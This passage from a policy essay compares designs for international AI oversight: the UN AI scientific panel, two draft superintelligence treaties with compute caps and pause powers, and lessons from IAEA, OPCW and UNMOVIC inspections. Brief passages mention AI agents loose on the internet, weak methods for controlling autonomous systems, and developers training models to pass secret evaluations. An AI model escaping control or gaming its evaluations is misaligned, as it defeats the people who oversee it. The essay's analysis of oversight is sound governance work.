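which means that p must exceed F ÷ (F + M). If missing a danger is 9 times as bad as a false alarm, staff should call the model dangerous when p is above 10%. If it is 99 times as bad, they should do so above 1%. At 5%, the model is therefore safe on the first view and dangerous on the second, with exactly the same evidence. Philosophers of science call this problem inductive risk.

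Governments could choose the ratio of M to F in advance, and staff could apply it. This would also help in an emergency, when the director-general might have only hours to act and would need to know how likely a danger had to be to justify a pause. Governments may find it hard to agree on a ratio, but they would be arguing about values openly, before they knew whose company was involved.

Some value judgments would remain with staff even then. They would choose which dangers to test for, and therefore which risks get a probability estimate, and they would decide how much evidence a claim needs before they publish it. The UN panel required a broad scientific consensus before including a finding, according to its co-chair Maria Ressa in The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026). That requirement protects the panel's credibility but excludes some early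 warnings that may prove right. Findings and responses can still be separated well enough to divide the work between staff and governments, provided staff explain these choices and let governments ask for different ones.

### How should governments get scientific advice?

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which the UN's weather and environment agencies set up in 1988, gives governments a large role in scientific advice. Governments help define the questions, scientists write the reports, and governments comment on the drafts. Government delegates then approve the summary for policymakers line by line, by consensus. The scientists can refuse changes that contradict the underlying report.

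A government that has approved every line of a summary will find it awkward to dispute later, but it can also hold up a sentence it dislikes. In 2014 delegates removed charts of emissions by country income group from one summary, though the material stayed in the longer report. The approval meetings have grown harder as climate change has become more politicised, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. A full cycle of reports takes six to seven years. Even if the length of task that AI can complete doubled only every seven months, it would grow more than a thousandfold in six years.

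The UN chose a faster design for AI. Governments agreed in August 2025 to create the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, and the General Assembly appointed its 40 members to three-year terms from a list proposed by the secretary-general. The panel first met on 3 March 2026 and published its preliminary report about four months later, on 1 July, without needing any government to approve the text. The report, which came out a week before OpenAI's agents reached the internet, warned that safeguards are not keeping pace with AI's capabilities and that few methods exist for controlling highly autonomous systems.

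That coincidence makes the panel look prescient, but it also shows the limits of annual reports. The members review existing research and have no right to demand a company's logs, so they could describe the general danger but not detect the agents already at work. Between annual reports they can publish shorter briefs, which get less scientific scrutiny. Their next annual report is due for a meeting of governments in May 2027.

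The panel's independence was contentious from the start. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, developing countries wanted governments to guide the panel's work and have more say in nominations, while richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. Governments also could not agree on the panel's rules of procedure, so they left them largely undefined. Four of the forty members have their main jobs at large US technology companies. In *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) complain that the panel has not explained how it secures and demonstrates its independence. That criticism is fair, though four members out of forty could hardly dictate the panel's conclusions. Its reliance on research that companies fund or publish may influence the conclusions more.

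The Carnegie Endowment (2024) had recommended two separate processes. The UN would produce broad reports over several years, with governments involved to give them legitimacy, while independent scientists would assess the risks of advanced AI every year. Carnegie warned that a purely scientific process under the UN could dilute the material on risks without gaining the UN's legitimacy. The panel's first report gives that warning some support, because it covers seven areas, from agriculture to child safety. But within a week, governments discussed the report at their first global meeting on AI, so the panel has attracted their attention without giving them control of the text.

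*AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025) suggested a compromise during the negotiations. Lall is the political scientist who found that agencies perform better when they are independent in practice. Under the proposal, a committee of 15 to 20 experts with no current ties to industry or government would meet monthly and write an annual report. A council of 40 states would meet three times a year. The experts' wording would stand unless two-thirds of the council voted to change it, and any state could record its disagreement in a footnote.

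| | IPCC | UN AI panel | Morse and colleagues' proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the text? | Scientists | 40 scientists and other experts | 15 to 20 experts |
| How can governments change it? | By consensus, line by line, in the summary | They can't | By a two-thirds vote on each change |
| How often does it report? | Every six to seven years | Every year | Every year |

With 40 states on the council, changing a sentence would take 27 votes, so 14 states could block a change to the experts' wording. A government that disliked a finding about its own companies could object in a footnote but couldn't delete the finding alone. For a subject that changes quickly, this seems better than the IPCC's rule, and it would give governments more reason to take the report seriously than if they had no part in it.

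One weakness of the proposal is that the council would also have to approve the finished report, by two-thirds if it could not reach consensus. The same 14 states that could protect a sentence could therefore block the whole document. Morse and colleagues reduce this problem by letting smaller groups of experts publish preliminary reports without the council's approval. A simpler solution would be to publish the annual report on a fixed date whether or not the council had approved it, with any amendments states had agreed on and any footnotes they had added by then.

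## What powers do drafted AI treaties give the director-general and staff?

Under two related draft treaties, an agency's staff could pause training runs, help decide which AI research is legal, and lower the compute limit overnight. States could undo most of these decisions, but how easily would depend on who sits on the council. Researchers, not government negotiators, wrote both drafts.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their September 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would cause human extinction. The book's website includes *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which would create an International Superintelligence Agency. In November 2025, Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a draft with much of the same wording but a very different council.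 MIRI's *Summary* (2026) outlines all fifteen articles of this later draft.

Both drafts define superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Both ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require advance reports of runs above 10²². These limits are very strict, since Scher and colleagues estimate that between 50 and 100 existing models were above 10²⁴ in mid-2025. People could keep using those models but could not train them further with more than 10²³ FLOP. The drafters call their numbers best guesses.

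### Two councils

The table compares the articles on the agency's structure (Article III) and on training (Article IV).

| | Book's treaty | MIRI's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Council | 15 members: the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected states | The United States and China at first |
| How the council decides | Mostly by majority | By consensus |
| Appointing or dismissing the director-general | Two-thirds of the council | Consensus |
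| Who pays for the staff | All member states | Council members |
| Approving a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Staff | A US and a Chinese inspector, both in writing |
| Pausing a run | Staff | Staff, but either country can veto |
| Exempting safe activities | Two-thirds of the council | Staff, but either country can veto |
| List of permitted techniques | None | Staff keep it, but either country can veto changes |

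The director-general would be harder to dismiss under MIRI's draft, because China and the United States would both have to agree. A director-general who angered only one of them would keep the job until the four-year term ended. That country could still veto the staff's decisions in the meantime, and it could refuse to agree to a budget or a second term.

Under Article III of the book's treaty, no single country has a veto. The council can dismiss the director-general by a two-thirds vote, but the text does not specify whether that means two-thirds of all 15 members or only of those who vote. Dismissal would take ten votes under the first reading, while seven could be enough under the second at a meeting of ten, the smallest number that can take a decision. The same question decided whether José Bustani kept his job as director-general of the OPCW. The treaty also does not require the council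 to give a reason for a dismissal.

### An urgent cut in the training limit

Suppose somebody discovers a technique that makes training about three times as efficient. A run at the legal limit could then produce a much more capable model than the negotiators expected, so the director-general lowers the limit from 10²⁴ to 3 × 10²³ FLOP. Such sudden jumps have happened before. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the operations needed by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to about two years of ordinary progress.

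Both drafts let the director-general make such a change immediately if "inaction poses a security risk". The change lasts thirty days and then needs the council's approval.

| | Book's treaty | MIRI's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | The limit falls to 3 × 10²³ | The limit falls to 3 × 10²³, but either country can probably veto the change |
| Day 30 | The lower limit still applies, unless an early vote can end it | The lower limit still applies if neither country has vetoed it |
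| Day 31, council split | 8 to 7 in favour: the lower limit stays. 7 to 7 with one abstention: it returns to 10²⁴ | One country in favour and one against: it returns to 10²⁴ |

In both drafts, the looser limit returns if the council deadlocks. A director-general who is right about the danger therefore has thirty days to convince governments, but a government that wants the old limit back may only need to wait. Under the book's treaty, six members could also defeat the change by staying away. Even if the other nine all supported the lower limit, they would be one short of the ten who must be present for a vote.

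The book's treaty does not make clear whether a lower limit set by the director-general is guaranteed to last thirty days. The council must look for consensus for 24 hours and then vote, and it rejects any change that lacks a majority. If the 24 hours begin when the director-general acts, the council could cancel the lower limit on day 2. If they begin only when the change comes up for renewal, the limit stays in place for the full thirty days.

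MIRI's draft has a similar problem. Scher and colleagues write in their commentary that the technical body, the draft's name for the secretariat, can decide quickly but that its decisions "must survive being vetoed by any Executive Council member". This general veto suggests that China or the United States could cancel the cut within hours. The thirty-day rule would then matter mainly when a country didn't object but wasn't ready to approve the change.

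Neither draft's Article III stops the director-general from issuing the same order again on day 31. If reissuing is allowed, the director-general could make a temporary power permanent by renewing the order every month, at least under the book's treaty, where no single government can veto it.

The texts also do not specify what happens to a run already in progress. Suppose a developer has approval for a 60-day run using 10²² FLOP a day, or 6 × 10²³ in all. Under the assumptions in MIRI's draft, this would take only about 117 Nvidia H100 chips. The run has used 2 × 10²³ FLOP when the director-general acts.

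If the limit applies to operations already performed, the developer can continue for ten more days and must then stop for twenty. If it applies to the planned total, the developer must stop at once and loses all thirty days. If earlier approvals remain valid, the new limit doesn't affect the run. Negotiators could settle this in one sentence, and they would need to, because the developer's government will probably argue that earlier approvals remain valid.

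By lowering the limit, the director-general could do something much more serious than cause a delay, because this would also widen the range of activity that might justify an attack. Both drafts presume that anyone who breaks the training limits without the staff's explicit authorisation is trying to build superintelligence. Article XII then allows a member state with credible evidence of such an attempt to use sabotage or military force as a last resort. The article requires force to be necessary and proportionate, which it would hardly be against a training run of 117 chips but might be against a much larger one.

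### Pauses, exemptions and permitted techniques

If monitoring reveals "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors", staff can also pause a run, or a whole class of runs, until they consider it safe to continue. Neither draft limits how long a pause can last. This power may matter more than the thirty-day rule, because a director-general whose lower limit lapsed on day 31 could try to pause every run between 3 × 10²³ and 10²⁴ FLOP instead. Staff would need some grounds from monitoring, but they would judge for themselves whether they had them.

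Either country could veto such a pause under MIRI's draft. The book's treaty gives the council general oversight of the staff but no specific procedure for lifting a pause. The council's 15 governments would have a clear deadline for reviewing a new limit but none for reviewing a pause order, which could have the same effect.

Staff can also make operators power down chips. Article VII of both drafts requires a shutdown if staff judge that current methods can't provide enough assurance that the chips are not doing prohibited work. At the IAEA, by contrast, a failure to verify has no formal consequences until the board votes. In the invented data-centre case, inspectors who couldn't tell training from ordinary use could have the whole site shut down without finding that anyone had broken a rule.

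Under the book's treaty, a medium-sized run may go ahead if staff don't reply within 30 days, but staff can extend the period as often as they like by giving notice that they need longer. A government can appeal against excessive delay to the director-general or the council. Under MIRI's draft, such a run needs explicit approval from people who represent the United States and China instead of the agency. This gives each government direct evidence of what the other's companies are doing, but a Chinese inspector could also hold up an American medical model during an unrelated trade dispute, or the reverse.

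The book's treaty generally gives the staff more power than MIRI's draft does, but less over exemptions. For activities such as safety tests, self-driving cars and medical technology, it requires the director-general to consider an exemption safe and two-thirds of the council to approve it. MIRI's draft lets the technical body grant exemptions unless a council member objects. The book's stricter rule makes sense because an exemption can permit a run above 10²⁴ FLOP, so a mistaken one could defeat the purpose of the treaty. However, the rule also means that six of the 15 governments could hold up a useful medical project.

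MIRI's draft adds a list of permitted techniques, which Scher and colleagues call a whitelist. Developers may use only listed techniques in runs above 10²² FLOP. An unfamiliar algorithm would then be a sign of forbidden research, and inspectors could spot it without first assessing how dangerous it was. But a harmless improvement would also be illegal until staff added it to the list, and either country could keep it off.

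Both drafts also restrict research. Under the book's treaty, a division of the secretariat classifies work on better training methods and more efficient AI chips as either banned or controlled, meaning that staff may review it. The ban also covers funding, teaching and publishing such work. Every member state sends a representative to this division, so government delegates would sit inside a body meant to be independent of governments. The treaty doesn't specify how they would vote. This may be the weakest part of its design, because a classification could end a scientist's career and nobody could tell whether staff or governments had made it.

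### Who decides that a state has cheated?

Under the drafts, the council decides whether a state has violated the treaty. In the book's treaty, eight of the council's 15 members can find a violation, and the accused state may vote if it is a member. The council can then require more monitoring, demand that the state give up AI hardware, or call for sanctions. The general consensus rule in MIRI's draft seems to mean that any finding against the United States or China would need that country's own agreement.

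The book's treaty repeats an ambiguity in the IAEA's Statute. Staff must keep information about declared training runs secret unless the agency "determines" that a run violates the treaty. If it does, they must give member states enough information "to determine whether a violation occurred". An accused government could dispute which determination counts, as Iran did.

Under the book's treaty, staff can start the process that leads to a challenge inspection, which the OPCW's director-general cannot do. They can bring a suspected site before the council based on the agency's own analysis of intelligence and whistleblowers' reports, but eight members must then vote for the inspection. The host must admit inspectors within 24 hours, although the team's members need its approval and come from lists agreed in advance. No state has to accept more than 20 such inspections a year unless the council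 raises the number.

One draft treaty lets the director-general publish the results of model tests if this may be necessary to reduce the chance of human extinction. MIRI's draft keeps details secret by default but includes the same exception. Governments could not undo this staff decision with a veto, because people would already know the results.

### What do other proposals leave to staff?

Other drafters have focused more on where to set limits than on who may change them. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) found proposed compute thresholds ranging from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a ten-thousandfold difference. *International AI Institutions* (Maas and Villalobos, 2023) reviewed 49 proposals for new AI institutions and listed whether to decide by consensus or majority vote as one of the open questions.

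The lowest of those thresholds comes from Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil's *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023). The treaty would commit states to negotiate an enforcement agency later, so it does not settle how much power the staff would have. States would review the limit themselves at least once a year in Geneva. That keeps rule-making with governments, but they would need a special meeting to respond to a discovery like the one in the scenario.

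Tolga Bilge's draft Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation would let only a joint international laboratory develop models above 10²³ FLOP, and would ban anyone from developing models above 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, according to Scholefield and colleagues. International officials would then build the most powerful models and study their safety. They would understand the technology far better than outside inspectors could, but somebody else would have to check their work.

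In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes leaving the approval of training runs to national regulators. An international agency would monitor and certify these regulators, and countries without a certificate could not import advanced chips. A certificate is in effect a compliance determination. If staff could withdraw it, they could cut off a country's chip imports, which is more power than the IAEA's inspectors have over any state. The United States, which designs most of the chips, would have much less to fear from losing its certificate.

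*Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), by the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI, recommended staff with much less power. The AI office it proposed in the UN Secretariat would connect a scientific panel, a regular policy dialogue and other new initiatives. Governments would share information about serious incidents voluntarily. The office's officials could influence what governments discuss but not demand a company's records.

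Scholefield and colleagues propose giving an international network of AI safety institutes the authority to pause development if the risks are unacceptable. Most such institutes belong to national governments, so this would be faster to set up than a new secretariat. It would also leave the decision to officials whose governments may want the model finished.

| Step | Book's treaty | MIRI's draft | Other proposals |
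|---|---|---|---|
| Setting the rule | Staff propose and a council majority approves; director-general alone for 30 days | Staff, subject to either country's veto; director-general for up to 30 days | Miotti: states, at a yearly review |
| Gathering information | Staff at declared sites; a council majority for challenge inspections | Staff and national inspectors; council consensus for challenge inspections | Belfield: an agency that monitors national regulators. UN High-level Advisory Body on AI: governments, voluntarily |
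| Technical finding | Staff | Staff, with separate US and Chinese checks | UN High-level Advisory Body on AI: a scientific panel surveys general risks |
| Compliance determination | Council majority | Council consensus | Belfield: an agency certifies national regulation |
| Response | Staff can pause runs; the council can call for sanctions; states can use force | The same, but either country can veto a pause | Belfield: no chip imports without a certificate. Scholefield and colleagues: safety institutes can pause development |

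### Would powerful states obey?

In *Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?* (2024), Wasil later warned against expecting too much from any of these institutions, arguing that the IAEA and the OPCW provide valuable verification but depend on powerful states for enforcement. The United States left the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran in 2018, which badly weakened the deal while inspectors were still checking compliance. Russia protected Syria from tougher measures in the Security Council. When the United States concluded in 2024 that Russian forces had used chemical weapons in Ukraine, the OPCW opened no official investigation.

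Wasil expects compliance to vary with politics, but thinks a treaty could still give safety researchers more time, perhaps 10 years or perhaps 50. On that view, being able to warn others early that a great power is about to break its promises matters more than being able to restrain it forever.

MIRI's draft fits this record better than the book's treaty does. It assumes that nothing will work without the United States and China, so it gives each country a veto instead of relying on both to accept defeat in a vote. As a result, the agency can do little against either of them. Under the book's treaty, eight governments could uphold a lower limit over American and Chinese objections, but both countries would know this before they signed, and neither has shown any interest in giving up so much control.

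Both drafts let states act on their own to make up for weak collective enforcement. The book's treaty requires "credible evidence" before a state uses force, but not a technical finding by the agency's staff, and the council reviews the action only afterwards. A government could therefore bomb a data centre based on its own intelligence, which might be no more reliable than the forged documents about Iraqi uranium. Staff have a role at the end, when they can certify that the dangerous activity has stopped and the attacks must cease. They would be more useful before the first strike, when inspectors might still find that the chips were not being used for the dangerous activity.

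## How can states hold staff to account without rewriting their findings?

Member states need some control over an agency's staff, who may be careless, biased or wasteful. But almost any tool for correcting bad staff can also be used to punish good staff for an unwelcome finding. States can reduce this risk by settling appointments, funding and methods before anyone knows which country the next case will involve. They can also publish their criticisms next to a finding instead of editing it.

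The first five instruments in the table work mainly before a finding, and the other five mainly after it.

| Instrument | How it works | Abuse it prevents | How a powerful state could misuse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate | States define what staff may investigate | Staff taking on work nobody gave them | Keep awkward subjects out, or insist on vague limits it can dispute later |
| Appointment | States choose the director-general for a fixed term | An incompetent or partisan head | Ask for favours in return for its vote, or block every candidate |
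| Staffing | States set hiring rules or lend their own experts | Cronyism, gaps in expertise | Place loyal people on the staff |
| Budget | States approve spending and pay dues | Waste | Pay late, or pay only for work it likes |
| Approved methods | States agree beforehand how staff will measure | Choosing a method to suit the case | Insist on a method its own sites will pass |
| Review | Outside experts check the finding | Errors, weak reasoning | Delay or dilute a report before publication |
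| Audit | Auditors check spending and management | Fraud, poor record-keeping | Use a minor failing to discredit a finding |
| Recall | States dismiss the director-general | Serious misconduct | Remove one who offends it |
| Courts | Judges hear complaints about the agency | Unlawful treatment of staff or inspected parties | Bury the agency in lawsuits |
| Expiry date | A power lapses unless states renew it | Temporary powers becoming permanent | Refuse renewal after an unwelcome finding |

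Powerful states have already used removals, appointments and mandate renewals against international bodies. The United States had José Bustani removed from the OPCW within five weeks and blocked appointments to the WTO's appeal court until it had no judges. Russia vetoed the renewal of the team that had blamed Syria for chemical attacks. Recall would be harder to abuse if it required written reasons and the votes of two-thirds of all members, a test that the motion against Bustani would have failed.

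Staff handle one case after another, so any step states take in response to one finding may influence the next. For example, a government that withholds its dues in October to protest against a September report may affect what staff write in November.

Governments also have to decide when to check on staff. *Controlling International Organisations*, by Da Conceição-Heldt, Isidro and Knecht, divides monitoring into "police patrols", which are routine checks, and "fire alarms", where governments wait for somebody to complain. Waiting for complaints is cheaper, but a state that receives an adverse finding will nearly always complain, so a complaint is weak evidence that staff made a mistake. Outside reviewers would learn more about an AI agency's work by re-examining a random tenth of its cases each year, and no government could choose which cases they reviewed.

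Routine checks achieve little if managers ignore the results. In the OPCW's *57th Session of the Advisory Body on Administrative and Financial Matters (ABAF)* (2024), an official reports that the organisation had closed 11 of 35 earlier recommendations from its external auditors. Some of the other 24 may just have needed more time.

### Inspectors on loan

The UN tried two ways of staffing an inspectorate in Iraq. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles, while the IAEA dealt with the nuclear programme. UNSCOM had no approved budget at first, so national governments lent and paid almost all its staff, and supplied its aircraft and most of its equipment. Its executive chairman, who did the job of a director-general, spent much of his time asking governments for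 money. This account comes from *Observations and Lessons Learned*, which UNSCOM's successor, UNMOVIC, wrote as it was closing down.

Borrowing staff had advantages. The first inspectors reached Iraq within two months, and some governments sent their best people. Few countries had anyone who had made chemical or biological weapons, so the UN would have struggled to recruit such experts quickly on its own. According to the Acronym Institute, UNSCOM and the IAEA uncovered programmes well beyond what outside intelligence agencies had suspected. In 1991, for example, Iraq admitted only to laboratory research on the nerve agent VX. UNSCOM had found evidence of much more by 1995, and the next year Iraq declared that it had produced 3.9 tonnes, as UNMOVIC's *Examples of lessons learned* (2005) recounts.

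But the lenders had interests of their own. Iraq complained for years that UNSCOM was collecting intelligence for hostile governments, and for a time it banned American inspectors. In January 1999, US officials told American newspapers that spies had worked undercover in the inspection teams. This gave Iraq a good argument for keeping inspectors out and made it harder for other governments to defend them, though it did not make UNSCOM's findings about VX less accurate.

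### An inspectorate with its own staff

The Security Council replaced UNSCOM in December 1999 with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC). Eleven members voted in favour and four abstained, including China, France and Russia (United Nations, 1999). The resolution creating UNMOVIC required its staff to be international civil servants under the UN Charter, which forbids them to take instructions from governments. UNMOVIC hired its staff on UN contracts and kept about a third of UNSCOM's experienced people. Governments could still give UNMOVIC intelligence but could not expect any in return.

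UNMOVIC also bought most of its own equipment. Even after the 2003 war, when it no longer had access to Iraq, it kept 60 staff in New York, a roster of 383 experts and standing arrangements with 11 outside laboratories, on a budget of about $12 million a year, according to the Arms Control Association. A 0.8% share of Iraq's oil sales had funded its inspections, so no donor could stop an inspection by withholding money.

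The Security Council still had to approve the choice of UNMOVIC's executive chairman, his plan for the organisation and its programme of work. A College of Commissioners, appointed as individuals, met every quarter to advise him and review his reports before they went to the Council. The Washington Institute, a think tank, objected that the Council was now supervising the chairman more than controlling Iraq. According to UNMOVIC's own history, some commissioners voiced national views, but the College was still useful as a sounding board.

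The objection is partly right, since the Council did gain influence over the chairman. But governments lost influence over individual inspectors, who no longer depended on them for a salary. That was probably a good trade, because a government can privately influence an inspector it employs, but it has to argue for changes to a work programme in front of the other members.

UNMOVIC also separated its inspectors from the analysts who assessed their results. Analysts who haven't argued with a site's managers may judge the evidence more impartially. UNMOVIC planned to rotate staff between the two jobs, but once inspections began, the two divisions competed for the same few experienced people. An AI agency would have the same difficulty if only a few of its staff could read a data centre's logs.

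### What inspectors reported before the 2003 war

Inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002, and over the next four months UNMOVIC carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites. On 7 March 2003, Mohamed ElBaradei told the Security Council that the IAEA had found no evidence or plausible indication that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons programme. UNMOVIC's chairman, Hans Blix, said his inspectors had found no sign of the mobile weapons laboratories that governments had described to them. They had found missiles that could fly further than the permitted 150 kilometres, and Iraq was destroying them under supervision.

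Blix reported that Iraq still had not accounted for some old stocks, including anthrax, and asked for months more to settle the remaining questions. The United States and the United Kingdom treated the gaps as signs of concealment and invaded on 20 March.

The US-led Iraq Survey Group then searched the country with more than a thousand people. Its 2004 report concluded that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical stockpile in 1991 and had not restarted its nuclear programme, although Saddam Hussein had hoped to resume weapons work once sanctions ended. The report's main author was Charles Duelfer, a former deputy head of UNSCOM. He says in the Yale-UN Oral History Project's *Interview with Charles Duelfer* (2000) that he joined UNSCOM on secondment from the State Department. His conclusion strongly supports the inspectors, because the US government, which led the search, had good reason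 to want to find weapons.

Independence was probably not the only reason UNMOVIC got it right. It also inherited UNSCOM's archives, and UNSCOM had already destroyed much of what there was to find. But UNMOVIC's staff had to tell the Security Council that they could not confirm claims by two of its permanent members, which would have been much harder for inspectors paid by those governments.

The inspectors' work made no difference to the decision to go to war. Independent staff can make a false claim more embarrassing to repeat, and several Council members cited the inspectors when they refused to authorise the invasion. But staff can't make a government wait for more evidence if it has already decided to act.

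Placing the burden of proof on Iraq made matters worse. Iraq had destroyed weapons in secret and kept poor evidence of this, so it could not prove that none were left. UNMOVIC warns that requiring a state to prove a negative leads to endless inspections. An AI agency would have the same problem if it asked a government to prove it had no hidden data centres. Staff could reduce the problem by stating separately what they found, what they looked for but did not find, and what they could not check.

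### How states use money

Most agencies rely on annual dues, unlike UNMOVIC, which received a share of Iraqi oil revenue. In 2026, two verification agencies nearly ran out of money because large members hadn't paid. Stricker (2026), in *Washington Reportedly Limits Funding to Key WMD Verification Agencies*, notes that the State Department had identified both agencies as directly advancing US security.

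Members still owed the IAEA €124.2 million in May, almost a third of the 2025 dues, according to the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 2*. In June the director-general told the board that the agency could pay for its operations only until mid-August. The European Union complained in *Board of Governors International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026) that more than half of the members had not yet paid for the year.

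By late November, the OPCW was missing about a quarter of its €83 million budget, largely because of unpaid US contributions (Deutsch, *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis*, 2026). The US had paid only 20% of its €17 million contribution by October, and the OPCW had used up its €8 million reserve (Times of Israel, *Missing US payments leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis*, 2026). The director-general asked every division to pause operational work from 1 December, according to TASS (*OPCW to partially suspend operations starting December 1*, 2026).

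Nothing suggests that the United States was punishing the OPCW for a finding. It has withheld money from many UN bodies, and a State Department spokesperson said the country cared about both the OPCW's mission and its efficiency. Even so, the missing money keeps inspectors from travelling to Syria, and staff may still wonder whether a finding that pleased the largest contributor would bring the money sooner.

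China and the United States are together responsible for about 45% of the IAEA's regular budget. When both were behind on their payments in 2023, Bloomberg's *UN Nuclear Watchdog Risks Running Out of Money on US, China Standoff* reported that countries have traditionally used the agency's funding to sway its decisions. China's envoy said at the time that the secretariat's "independent role" must rest on members' "understanding and support". This suggests that funding may give members influence over the staff's findings, but it does not show that anyone changed a report.

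The IAEA's members lose their vote only once they are about two years behind on their contributions, so a large payer can do a lot of damage before it suffers any penalty. The European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5* records a proposal by the agency's staff to raise its reserve to one-twelfth of the regular budget. Suppose the agency spends evenly through the year, China and the United States pay nothing, and every other member pays in January. The other members' 55% of the budget would last 6.6 months and the reserve would add one more, so the money would run out in mid-August. To last the whole year, the agency would need a reserve of 45% of the budget, more than five times the proposed size.

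Governments can also gradually reduce an agency's resources by freezing its budget. If prices rise by 3% a year, a frozen budget loses about a quarter of its value in ten years (1 ÷ 1.03¹⁰ ≈ 0.74). The OPCW had a frozen budget for roughly a decade before members agreed to a limited increase for 2022 and 2023, according to its then director-general, whom The Trench quotes.

Voluntary contributions fill some of the gaps, but donors usually choose what they pay for. In November 2023, the US mission in Vienna announced that the US would give €1 million, on top of its dues, towards the €2.2 million that the IAEA needed to verify Iran's nuclear programme. That work was worth funding, but inspecting a suspicious site in a country that interests no rich donor would have to be funded from a shrinking regular budget, in competition with other work. In November 2026, Germany gave the OPCW €1.4 million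 and Spain gave €350,000. Both gifts were tied to particular purposes and did not reduce the general shortfall, according to Sada El-Balad's *منظمة حظر الأسلحة الكيميائية قد تعلق أنشطتها في يناير 2027* (2026).

John Carlson and John Tilemann, a former chief of staff to two IAEA directors-general, warn in APLN's *Funding Crisis Leaves UN Nuclear Watchdog Begging for Resources* that such money can give donors undue influence over the agency's priorities. They describe the late payments by its two largest contributors as bullying. The current director-general, Rafael Grossi, was more diplomatic in August, when he was running for UN secretary-general. TASS's *UN needs to rebuild trust with major donors* reports him saying that US withholding of funds from the UN was not "illogical", though he added that dues are an obligation. He may have believed that, but a candidate for secretary-general also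 needs to avoid an American veto. A one-term limit would not remove a director-general's hope of a better post elsewhere, so an AI treaty could also bar them from seeking another international office for a few years after leaving.

### Two laboratories for every sample

Scientific safeguards can catch mistakes without giving governments any say over the result. When OPCW inspectors send a sample away for analysis, the Chemical Weapons Convention requires them to use at least two laboratories that the organisation has approved in advance. The OPCW's own laboratory splits the sample and sends the parts out under code numbers, along with control samples, some clean and some spiked with a known chemical. The analysts do not know which are which. Laboratories must pass regular tests to keep their approval, and they fail if they report a chemical that isn't there.

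Suppose that each laboratory has a probability f of wrongly reporting a nerve agent, and that there is a probability c that somebody contaminated the sample before the OPCW split it. The chance that both laboratories report a nerve agent that was never at the site is

c + (1 − c) × f²

If two laboratories each have a 2% chance of making an independent error, the chance that both are wrong is 0.04%, or one in 2,500. If there is also a 1% chance of an error that affects both, the figure rises to about 1.04%, and adding a third laboratory would hardly reduce it. Repeating an analysis guards against independent errors but not shared ones, which is why inspectors also seal samples and record who has handled them.

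States can still misrepresent the results. After the 2018 Salisbury poisoning, Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, announced that a Swiss laboratory had found traces of BZ, a different agent. The OPCW explained that one of its control samples had contained a chemical used to make BZ. With this safeguard, the OPCW could answer clearly, though it had to disclose part of its quality control to do so. Split samples would not have settled the dispute over Douma, where experts disagreed about how to interpret victims' symptoms.

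### What would the equivalents be for AI?

Some of these safeguards exist in the network of national AI safety institutes, which nine countries and the EU launched in November 2024. In late 2024 the American and British institutes both examined an Anthropic model and an OpenAI model before release. Institutes in the network also ran the same tests on Llama 3.1, a Meta model whose weights anyone can download, to see whether their results agreed. They found that small differences in method could change a model's score.

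This is the closest thing AI has to a split sample, but it is voluntary. The institutes could easily share Llama because Meta had published it, but the developers of most frontier models decide who gets access. An agency would need the right to give the same model to two institutes, neither of which should belong to the developer's home country. At least one should write its own tests, because a bug in shared software could give both institutes the same wrong result.

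When the institutes disagree, the agency should publish both results. In the invented data-centre case, one institute might estimate that the chips averaged 30% of their peak speed and another 40%, which would put their totals on opposite sides of the limit. A council that saw only the average of the two totals would not know that the institutes disagreed about whether the run was legal.

Parts of the institutes' test protocols are also public already. In 2024 Britain's institute released its evaluation software, Inspect, for anyone to use, and the institutes have described the methods of their joint tests. But an agency can't publish its questions, because developers could train models to answer them. Before testing begins, it could instead publish the scoring rules and a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the full set of questions. A reviewer with access to the questions could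 then tell if staff had changed even one, because the code would no longer match.

The network appears to have no formal procedure for recording dissent. In an AI agency, any member of an evaluation team could have the right to attach a short signed note to the finding, and the lead authors would have to answer it in the same document. A government might encourage a sympathetic evaluator to write one, but readers could judge the argument for themselves. It can be much worse when dissent first appears as a leak, as the OPCW's handling of Ian Henderson and Brendan Whelan shows.

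Conflict-of-interest rules would also protect the agency from industry influence. Evaluators could be required to sell their shares in AI companies, stay out of cases involving an employer they left less than two years ago, and wait a year before joining a company they had tested. These rules would shrink an already small pool of recruits, so the agency might have to pay people during the waiting year. The network has no publicly known common rule of this kind, but national laws address some of these conflicts. US law bars federal officials from working on matters that affect their own finances, and British civil servants may need permission before taking certain outside jobs.

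Those laws do not protect evaluators from their own governments. The institutes' staff mostly work for national governments, as UNSCOM's inspectors did, so an AI agency that borrowed them would have the same main weakness as UNSCOM. It could instead copy UNMOVIC's roster by training the institutes' experts in advance and hiring them on its own contracts for each mission. It would also need UNMOVIC's rule on intelligence. Governments could tell the agency about a suspicious data centre, but an evaluator on loan from one of them could not tell her government what she had learned about a rival's models.
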